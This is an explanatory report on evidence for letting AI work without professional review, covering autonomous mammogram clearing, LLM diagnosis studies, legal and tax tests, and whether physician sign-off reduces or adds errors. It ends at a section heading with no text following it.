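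On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for what its own post calls the first certified AI product to report a screening mammogram as normal "with no radiologist reading it." The certificate covers organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist must read every examination that the AI does not classify as clearly normal, according to the press release in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026). A monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection, and returns the site to full human reading if any of these move outside set limits.

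That monitoring addresses the problem that the NHS researchers met in London. It is harder to say how well it works, because interval cancers take years to appear. Recall rates change within weeks, but in London they varied so much from week to week that the researchers found drift difficult to detect.

The evidence for clearing images is also weaker than the announcement suggests. Vara cites PRAIM, a German study with more than 460,000 women, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested radiologists who chose when to use AI support. Neither the post nor the press release says how many cancers the autonomous mode misses, and Vara has not named the body that certified it. For now, AITIC's result with a competitor's product is better public evidence for this kind of use than anything in Vara's announcement.

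A CE mark permits a company to sell a device, but national rules decide whether a hospital may use it. British regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign each report, so autonomous reporting of X-rays is illegal in Britain. The US statute also makes autonomous reporting of mammograms illegal. Vara does not expect any programme to adopt the autonomous mode immediately.

### What radiologists object to

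Few of radiologists' objections now concern average accuracy. *ESR Essentials* accepts that in published studies AI has generally had higher sensitivity than radiologists and slightly lower specificity. Nash and colleagues, mostly British clinicians who think autonomous reporting could be feasible, describe the practical difficulties in the most detail.

Doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. An image that is unremarkable for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease could be alarming for a 20-year-old. Radiologists also report what the image means for that patient. A lifelong smoker who has a cough and is losing weight may need a further scan even if the X-ray is clear. Nash and colleagues propose that the profession or its regulator should define "normal" before hospitals use such software. Context matters much less in screening, because the women being screened have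 no symptoms, and Vara's certificate excludes patients who do.

Auditing is a harder problem. Hospitals now find mistakes partly by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, which they cannot do if no radiologist has written one. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the images that the AI has cleared. This would catch a sudden failure but would be unlikely to catch a gradual one. At the rate in AITIC, a sample of 1,000 cleared examinations would contain an average of about 0.55 missed cancers, so more than half of such samples would contain none. If the AI's miss rate doubled, a third of the samples would still contain none. To detect a gradual decline, a programme would have to sample tens of thousands of images or match its records against a cancer registry, which would take years to give an answer.

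Small groups of patients raise the same difficulty. The London researchers found no systematic disadvantage for any ethnic group, but their data included only 21 women of mixed ethnicity with cancer. They estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which takes about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

Radiologists also worry that if AI reads the easy images, they would spend the whole day on difficult ones, get more tired and have less sense of what a healthy image looks like. Nash and colleagues would mix some normal images back into the lists of radiologists and trainees. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* raises an equally plausible opposite worry, that reading mostly normal images may itself make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormal one. Only measurements from services that have made the change could settle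 this.

Public opinion may be the largest obstacle. Nash and colleagues cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 80 percent of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5 percent supported autonomous AI. Nash and colleagues would label AI reports as such and let patients opt out, which British data protection law may require anyway. An opt-out would cost a screening programme little, since it would still employ radiologists to read the images the AI does not clear.

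### Why screening came first

The devices that regulators have allowed to work alone all answer one narrow question about one kind of image or sample. Nearly all the information the AI needs is there, so it does not have to interview the patient or work out what is missing from the notes. It also does not have to make a diagnosis. Vara says about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, so a program that recognises only the most obviously normal ones can save a great deal of work while referring any doubtful ones to a doctor.

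In screening, biopsies and follow-up also eventually show which women had cancer. The NHS researchers could therefore test their system on more than 100,000 women whose outcomes were already on record, without putting any of them at risk. Double reading, which the programme already paid for, also gave them human readings to compare with the system's. Old records of medical or legal advice would make a poorer test, because they show only what happened after the advice the person received.

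The diabetic eye test shows that a regulator can assess an AI without waiting for patient outcomes. Nobody followed those patients to see who went blind. It was enough to compare the AI with a reading centre that worked independently of it and had better images. Chest X-rays are a less favourable case because experts disagree about what counts as normal. The AI has to be so cautious with them that it sometimes clears only a minority of healthy patients.

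## Evidence from diagnosis, legal work and other expert judgement

A doctor seeing a patient with stomach pain has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop looking, whereas reading a screening image means answering a single yes-or-no question. Two good doctors may handle the same patient differently. Researchers have recently compared AI with professionals on this kind of open-ended work, mostly in medicine. There is now good evidence that AI can find the right diagnosis in written notes at least as often as doctors do, but much less evidence on how often it makes grave errors or how well it does before anyone has written the notes.

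### Second opinions on emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments with o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI models that reason step by step before answering. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency department patients at a Boston hospital. For three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two experienced doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the notes available by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them.

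| Lists with the right diagnosis or one very close to it | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the better doctor by nine patients on arrival but by only two on admission, and a lead of two could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also weak because it included only two doctors, both of whom practised internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. The scorers gave the same mark only 54 percent of the time, so what counted as nearly right was partly a matter of opinion.

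Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release's claim that the AI had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. The AI had only listed possible diagnoses for a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues accept that emergency doctors often face more urgent decisions than the exact diagnosis, such as whom to treat first and who can go home.

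When an AI lists possible diagnoses, someone else still has to make the hardest choice, which is deciding between them. On 143 published teaching cases, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3 percent of the time but put it first in only 52 percent of cases. A doctor who reads the list can order tests to decide between the entries, but an AI used autonomously would have to make that choice itself.

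The widest gap came from five written cases about treatment decisions, on which the model earned 89 percent of the points and doctors who could look things up earned 34 percent. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study. The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap is not clear evidence that the model is better than the doctors. One reason for caution is that a scoring guide with a point for each correct item favours long answers, and a doctor may leave out steps that seem obvious.

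Although o1-preview was well ahead on several measures of average quality, only one measurement was aimed at serious errors. In 18 teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that are dangerous to overlook, appeared in each list. The model named 92 percent of them in the median case, but 62 percent or fewer in a quarter of the cases. On this small test, it did not do significantly better than the doctors or GPT-4, an older model.

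### Simulated patients

In June 2026 *Nature* published studies of two systems that do more of a doctor's job. MIRA, developed by researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg, works inside a copy of a hospital's electronic record system, where it questions the patient, orders tests, interprets the results and prescribes treatment. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated more than 500 real emergency cases, using virtual patients whose answers came from the original records.

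In 311 cases that doctors also worked through with the same tools, MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis 87.8 percent of the time. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives 78.1 percent for experienced specialists and 71.1 percent for a mixed group of specialists and doctors still in training. Specialists who did not know whose recommendations they were reviewing found no dangerous drug interactions and no wrong doses for patients with kidney disease. MIRA also recognised every patient who needed to be admitted. That is encouraging, but even if all 574 patients in the study had needed admission, the rule of three would only put the rate of missed admissions below about 1 in 200.

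The virtual patients made the task easier in one important way, because they could only repeat what was in the written record. If the original doctor never asked about a recent trip abroad, MIRA couldn't find out about it by asking. Every patient also had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, whereas emergency doctors see many people who have something rarer or nothing serious. The records are in a public database, so the models underneath MIRA may have been trained on some of them. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, the doctors came from internal medicine, radiology and the treatment of blood diseases and cancer, so emergency specialists might have done better.

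The other system, Google's AMIE, manages patients over several visits. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases. Actors played the patients by text chat, and specialists judged the treatment plans without knowing who had written them. They rated AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95 percent of cases and the doctors' plan in 72 percent. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), gave 88 and 74 percent, so the size of AMIE's lead is less certain than the fact that it led.

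Much of that lead may come from following guidelines closely. The case writers built each case around two sets of British guidance, and AMIE searched the guidance before it wrote a plan. The doctors had the same documents, but they practised in India and Canada, so a doctor who followed good local practice could have lost marks. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted in The Decoder, thought many of AMIE's advantages lay in the precision and completeness of its plans, not in "clear differences in clinical correctness." Still, a plan that leaves out the dose or the date of the next blood test can harm a patient.

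Palepu and colleagues also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, which are relevant to the AI prescribing that some states are considering. Even on the easier questions, and with drug references to consult, AMIE got 73.8 percent right and the doctors got 67.4 percent. The researchers kept only questions that Google's model needed the reference to answer, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary prescribing.

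### Real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AMIE with real patients at a clinic in Boston. The study recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments but did not need emergency care. Each described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the appointment. A physician watched every chat by video link, with instructions to stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk.

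The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They made remarks to patients in three cases, once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. A hundred chats without a stop show that the rate of stops is below about 3 percent, which is enough to justify a larger supervised trial but not to remove the supervisor.

For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one 90 percent of the time, and its first choice was right 56 percent of the time. Although AMIE could not examine the patients, blinded evaluators found no significant difference between it and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The study was small enough that it could easily have missed a real difference, and it was not designed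 to show non-inferiority.

The reference standard was also flawed, because the clinic sent AMIE's list to the clinicians before the appointments, and in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the answers that the researchers marked it against. Its accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 confirmed cases, but still high. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one because the chats had become slow, so they tested neither version on more than about 50 patients.

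The Kenyan trial mentioned earlier was far larger, but it tested an aid for clinicians rather than autonomous use. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in 2025. The clinics randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are not doctors but treat patients independently, to work with or without a program that checked their notes. An earlier study of the same program, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who used it.

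In the randomised trial, blinded reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the program, but their patients did no better. According to the medical reference service epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. Failures were so rare that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.8, and the range is wider after allowing for patients who shared a clinician. The trial therefore doesn't show that the program was useless, but it does show the risk of substituting experts' opinions of a written plan for patient outcomes, and most of the studies above rely on such opinions.

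Michigan Public (2026) describes one of the program's successes, a baby whose heart defect a clinical officer said she would otherwise have missed. Someone still had to listen to the baby's chest with a stethoscope and hear the murmur.

### Legal research and invented citations

Evidence about legal work is weaker. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to research tools that the main legal publishers sell to lawyers. Depending on the tool, 17 to 33 percent of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer. The tools dated from 2024, and no lawyers answered the same questions for comparison. In an October 2025 test by the company Vals AI, AI products scored 74 to 78 percent on about 200 research questions, and lawyers scored 69 percent. Both tests measured only answers to research questions, which are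 the first step in writing a brief or advising a client.

Invented citations receive much more attention. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI had made up. It passed 500 cases in late 2025. This count does not give an error rate because nobody knows how many court papers lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI.

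A case enters the count only if the AI invents something, the filer doesn't check it, and somebody notices. Suppose people file a million AI-assisted papers, the AI invents a citation in 10 percent of them, 2 percent of those go unchecked, and courts notice half of the unchecked ones. The count is 1,000. If the AI invents a citation in only 1 percent of papers but 20 percent of those go unchecked, the count is still 1,000, although the second AI is ten times as reliable.

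The count also reflects lawyers' carelessness, at least as much as it reflects the AI's reliability. Siva's article in Bloomberg Government notes that the Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court, requires lawyers to certify that a person has verified AI-assisted filings. If every court did this and lawyers complied, the count would fall even if the models did not improve.

It also doesn't capture the errors that ought to worry clients most, which are misreading a real case and omitting the client's best argument. These take much longer to notice than a citation to a nonexistent case, which an opponent can discover in a minute. Lawyers made both mistakes long before AI, but nobody has a good estimate of how often, so the second premise cannot be tested for legal advice.

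### Tax returns and engineering

Tax returns are easier to mark because there is usually one correct figure for each line. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Michael Bock and colleagues gave leading models the information for 51 simplified US federal returns. The best model completed fewer than a third correctly. The models misused tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged who was eligible for a credit. Paid preparers must sign the returns they prepare, though federal law does not require all of them to hold a licence.

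The test used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's, and gave them no tax software to do the arithmetic. The result therefore probably greatly underestimates what an AI product could do now. The test is also a weak measure of reliability because it treated a return that was wrong by ten dollars the same as one that was wrong by ten thousand. None of these legal and tax tests counted serious errors separately.

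The SysML study described earlier tested only the format of an engineering design, which is a small part of what an engineer certifies by sealing it.

### What a licensing exam shows

Language models now score well on many of the written exams that doctors and lawyers have to pass. When a person passes, it shows that they know enough to begin, but licensing also relies on other evidence, such as the years a new doctor has already spent seeing patients under supervision. Examiners can also assume many basic abilities, because someone who has learned enough medicine to pass can almost certainly read a label, remember what the patient said five minutes ago and recognise that a patient is frightened.

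The models that miscounted steaming coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* would have little trouble with most questions in a medical exam. An exam for people need only test the harder ability, because people who have it can usually be relied on to have the easier one too. An AI system can have one without the other, so a test has to cover both.

Exam marks don't measure how often a doctor or a model makes mistakes in practice. A candidate may pass with a quarter of the answers wrong but will not harm a quarter of their patients, because examiners choose difficult questions and working doctors can look things up or ask a colleague. A model that scores 95 percent might be wrong less than 5 percent of the time in routine work, or more often if the work depends on things the exam leaves out. Its training data may also have included the questions. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing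 o1-preview's accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ended. It scored 79.8 percent on the earlier cases and 73.5 percent on the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares the recent tests of AI reasoning to licensing exams, since both isolate complex reasoning from the rest of medical practice. In the commentary that accompanied the *Science* paper, Hopkins and Cornelisse write that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor." That is true, but a failed exam would still be a good reason to keep an AI away from patients, so a pass is a sensible condition for starting a trial.

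### Who gathered the information

The medical studies differ most in how much of the work people had already done before the AI began.

| Study | Patients | AI model | Where the AI's information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | 76 real patients, from records | o1 | Notes by hospital staff |
| MIRA | 574 real cases, replayed | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Its own questions and test orders, answered from records |
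| AMIE, simulated visits | 100 invented cases, played by actors | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Its own questions by text chat |
| AMIE, Boston clinic | 98 real patients | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Flash | Its own questions by text chat |
| Kenyan trial | 9,691 real patients | GPT-4o | Notes by clinical officers |

A doctor who writes that a patient has "crushing chest pain" has already done much of the diagnosis by judging which of the patient's complaints matters and putting it into words that a model will recognise. A model's high score in diagnosing from such notes supports using AI for second opinions, but offers less support for letting AI see patients alone. The best evidence on AI seeing patients alone comes from 98 patients at a single clinic, all of whom a clinician saw afterwards.

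Text also leaves out what a doctor sees, hears and feels. This omission matters little for some reserved tasks, such as checking a renewal request against a medication list, but a great deal for others, such as deciding whether a child with a fever is seriously ill. Regulators could use this difference to decide which tasks to consider first.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight prominent comparisons of AI with physicians from 2024 to 2026. None put the AI in contact with a patient who was actually ill, and the main results the paper reports are scores and accuracy rates rather than counts of serious errors. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a better design at two Nigerian clinics. It had physicians examine and treat the same patients whose care plans they were judging, and used laboratory tests to check for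 common conditions. Unlike a reviewer who reads only the notes, a physician who has seen the patient can notice that a plan rests on a wrong or missing fact.

### Results from older models

Nearly all of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and *Science* published the emergency results almost 17 months later. The *Nature* studies of MIRA and AMIE used models at least as old as o1.

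The published scores probably underestimate what AI can do now, because they come from older models. On the five treatment cases, GPT-4 earned 42 percent of the points and o1-preview, a later model, earned 89 percent. AMIE's developers built an elaborate system around Gemini 1.5 Flash to make it consult guidelines and check its reasoning. The Decoder reports that when they put the same system around the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system's advantage over the plain model almost vanished, because the newer model could do most of this unaided. Mistakes that a 2024 model made are therefore weak evidence for rejecting AI diagnosis.

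Approving a new model based on an older one's results would be just as weak. Better average performance does not guarantee fewer grave errors, and o1-preview's large gains over GPT-4 did not clearly extend to cannot-miss diagnoses.

Researchers are testing newer models, though again often on invented patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares eight physicians with systems including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 synthetic consultations in Polish. These tests are quick to repeat, and a hospital can also run each new model on stored cases, as described earlier.

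A trial with real patients takes months, and the developer may release another model before it ends. The Boston researchers changed models in the middle of theirs. Regulators could never complete a full trial of every version, so the workable course is to approve the version that went through the trial and admit a successor only after it has matched or beaten that version on the stored cases and then worked for a time under supervision. Accepting successors automatically would mean approving systems that no patient had used.

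## Whether a professional's sign-off makes AI work safer

When evidence of an AI system's reliability is incomplete, the usual compromise is to let the system do the work and have a professional approve the result. This review can make the results less accurate, because a reviewer who can correct the AI's errors can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the AI is right in most cases, the reviewer has more opportunities to introduce errors than to correct them.

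### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of these errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. If *e* is 2 percent, *d* is 50 percent and *f* is 3 percent, the final error rate is about 3.9 percent, nearly twice the rate without review. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 100 errors and adds 294 new ones.

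Review reduces errors only if *f* is smaller than *ed*/(1 − *e*), which is about 1 percent in this example. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent, so a reviewer has to be more reliable at leaving correct answers alone as the AI improves. The reviewer would also see only one error in every 500 cases, which makes it hard to stay alert.

Review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors, if it removes enough serious ones. Suppose 10 of the AI's 200 errors are serious, and the reviewer catches 9 of them but only 91 of the 190 minor ones, which keeps *d* at 50 percent. Suppose also that all 294 errors the reviewer adds are minor. Review then cuts serious errors from 10 to 1 and raises minor errors from 190 to 393, which is worthwhile if one serious error counts as more than about 23 minor ones. If nine of the added errors were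 serious, there would be as many serious errors as before review and about twice as many minor ones.

### How often reviewers miss the AI's errors

People tend to accept a computer's advice without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it lowers *d*. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The AI was simulated and made far more errors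 than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures are a rough guide to *d* at best.

Teaching doctors about AI does not remove automation bias. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others and were 18 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. Since their other three cases came with correct advice, the drop on the flawed cases was presumably larger. Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers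 Clinicians Wrong*, about 30 percent of the participants did not use it.

Source references can make a professional's check of AI work less reliable, even though they should make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with the sources it cited. When the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but it is plausible that the sources misled physicians, because a source can discuss the right disease without establishing the AI's conclusion about it.

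Time pressure also affects how safely professionals use AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what share of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The experts had limited time for half of the images. In about 7 percent of assessments, an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of inaccurate AI advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. Overall, the AI still improved the experts' accuracy.

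Some studies find a much smaller problem. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI advice to pathologists in which accuracy fell after the advice in only 0.6 percent of observations, and pathologists adopted an AI error in only 0.2 percent. These are shares of all observations, so they may be low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes and found none. That is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught.

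People who notice an error may also fail to correct it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low, the kind a service would most want a person to check. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29 percent of the time.

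### AI alone against AI with a professional

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published are enough to calculate all three quantities in the formula. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions physicians made (*e* = 12.5 percent). Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (*d* = 34 percent) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right (*f* = 10 percent). Seeing the AI's answers cut the physicians' error rate from 29.2 to 17.4 percent, but the AI alone would have had an error rate of only 12.5 percent.

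In 61 decisions, a physician started with a wrong answer, saw the right one and did not adopt it. In another 44, the physician and the AI were both wrong from the start, and the physician never found the right answer. Automation bias accounted for fewer of the errors. Physicians who had started out right gave way to a wrong AI answer 17 times, and without those cases the final error rate would still have been 15.1 percent. Reviewers who had not already committed to an answer would probably overturn fewer correct outputs but also catch fewer errors.

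Reviewers overturn correct outputs in real services too. In the NHS second-reader study, arbiters overturned correct AI outputs for some of the women with cancer.

Randomised trials of diagnosis have had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between physicians who could use GPT-4 and physicians who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent, compared with 76 percent for the physicians using it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials, one on treatment decisions and one on diagnosis, in which AI improved physicians' scores, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

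Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found that the effect of combining them depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 when people were better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

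These averages should not settle the matter for any particular task. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included the AI alone, and the results varied widely. The better of the two is also a demanding benchmark, because chance helps decide which one comes out ahead in a small experiment. In most such studies, people use the AI's help to produce their own answer, whereas a person signing off work approves or rejects an existing one.

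A reviewer can in principle improve the work of an AI that is more accurate than they are. The theoretical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that a person who weighed all the evidence correctly would make the team at least as accurate as either party alone. But if both rely on much the same evidence and the person treats the AI's view as independent confirmation, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information the AI lacks, such as what the patient said in the consulting room, and least useful when they review the same image or notes.

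Whether a professional's review improves accuracy also depends on what counts as an error. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts checked an AI's marking of brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They were typically no better than the AI at identifying individual awakenings, but often more accurate on the total counts that matter for patients.

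### The JAMA essay against mandatory review

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

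Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two main reasons why a physician's review may not make AI work safer. One is algorithm aversion, in which people override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About three-quarters of studies find this effect, and it is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling. Physicians who leave a task to AI may get worse at it, as some doctors who perform colonoscopies already have. In terms of the formula, aversion raises *f* and deskilling lowers *d*. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

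Much depends on whether AI is consistently better, and the essay's case for this is weaker. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. According to epocrates, it makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Yet breast screening, which is part of radiology, has the best evidence for letting AI handle some cases without a doctor, so a conclusion about a whole specialty can evidently be wrong for one narrow task within it.

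Two of the authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. In another essay, Vinod Khosla discloses an investment in a start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants, so he could profit from supervised AI as well. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors selected, but they do not refute the argument.

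Emanuel and Baker-Butler defended the essay in a reply to Robert Wachter, a physician who had criticised it. In the reply, which appears in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), they cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI questioned the patient online and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patient with access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were rated worse than the AI's. This is better evidence than a written case because the AI gathered its own information. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the study may be weaker evidence about review than Emanuel and Baker-Butler suggest. Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has well-organised facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He thinks the essay neglects what else physicians do for patients, and how long patients will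 continue to value it.

### What the medical associations and Ranji reply

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), says that "physicians have to be in the loop". He doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. His comments are a fair objection to replacing doctors altogether, but they are weaker support for requiring a doctor to approve every test result or routine renewal, and arguably count against that requirement. Littrell's (2026) *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, citing *Wired*, reports that Whyte also criticised some of the studies in the essay for being simulations.

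In an ethics paper published on 31 August, the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) accepts that AI can improve the quality and efficiency of care but wants its use grounded in clinical integrity and professionalism. Physicians should use AI output to inform their judgement, never to replace it, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). The college also considers deskilling an ethical risk that physicians must manage, and its critics agree about the danger. Requiring physicians to exercise judgement does not by itself preserve the skill they need to do so.

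A month later the AMA, the ACP and four other physicians' organisations said jointly that calling AI inherently better informed than physicians undermines patients' trust. They named nobody, but the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had made a very similar claim about AI the day before. The incomes of the organisations' members depend on the outcome of this debate, as do the Khoslas' investments.

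The physician Sumant Ranji makes a better objection, which is that most studies favouring AI measure steps in care, such as how well it takes a history or follows a guideline. Hospitals spent decades improving measurable steps like these and learned that patients did not always benefit. Ranji therefore wants comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, their experience and any unintended harm before AI replaces either clinicians or teams of clinicians and AI. The same standard should apply to mandatory review. Nobody has yet shown that a doctor's signature on an AI's work improves patients' health, so the lack of outcome data does not justify keeping the signature as a safety measure.

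### When the signature only moves the blame

Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment even if AI becomes better at diagnosis, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome (reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). This reasonably describes a doctor choosing a treatment with a patient, but it fits badly when the doctor is approving a long queue of finished decisions about people they have never met.

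If a doctor has to approve 200 prescription renewals in an hour, each gets 18 seconds. The doctor can check little in that time, but the signature still makes the doctor the obvious person to blame. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether this is fair to a physician who has learned to trust an AI because it was right the last 20 times. When the AI fails, the physician is the one "holding the bag." The company that sells the AI and the clinic that sets the pace both benefit from this. Patients may be worse off than with no signature, because, as *READY or Not* (2026) notes, mandatory oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to check.

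The threat of blame also changes how reviewers behave. Richard Anderson, who heads a malpractice insurer, explains in Littrell's article that a doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation has violated the standard of care if the patient then does badly. If the patient does well, nobody sues, but the doctor gains no legal protection. A cautious signer will therefore overrule the AI whenever it departs from customary practice, including when it is right. Blame may thus make reviewers more attentive to some errors while also leading them to reject more correct recommendations.

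A signature is a real check only if the signer can see the evidence behind the output, has time to consider it and can refuse without penalty. To estimate *d*, a clinic can add cases with known errors to the queue, count how many the reviewers correct and intercept those cases before they reach a patient. It can also have a second professional examine a sample of the outputs that reviewers overturned, to see how often they overturn correct ones. If reviewers approve nearly everything, including the planted errors, the clinic should not describe their approval as a safeguard.

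### Every case, escalated cases or a sample
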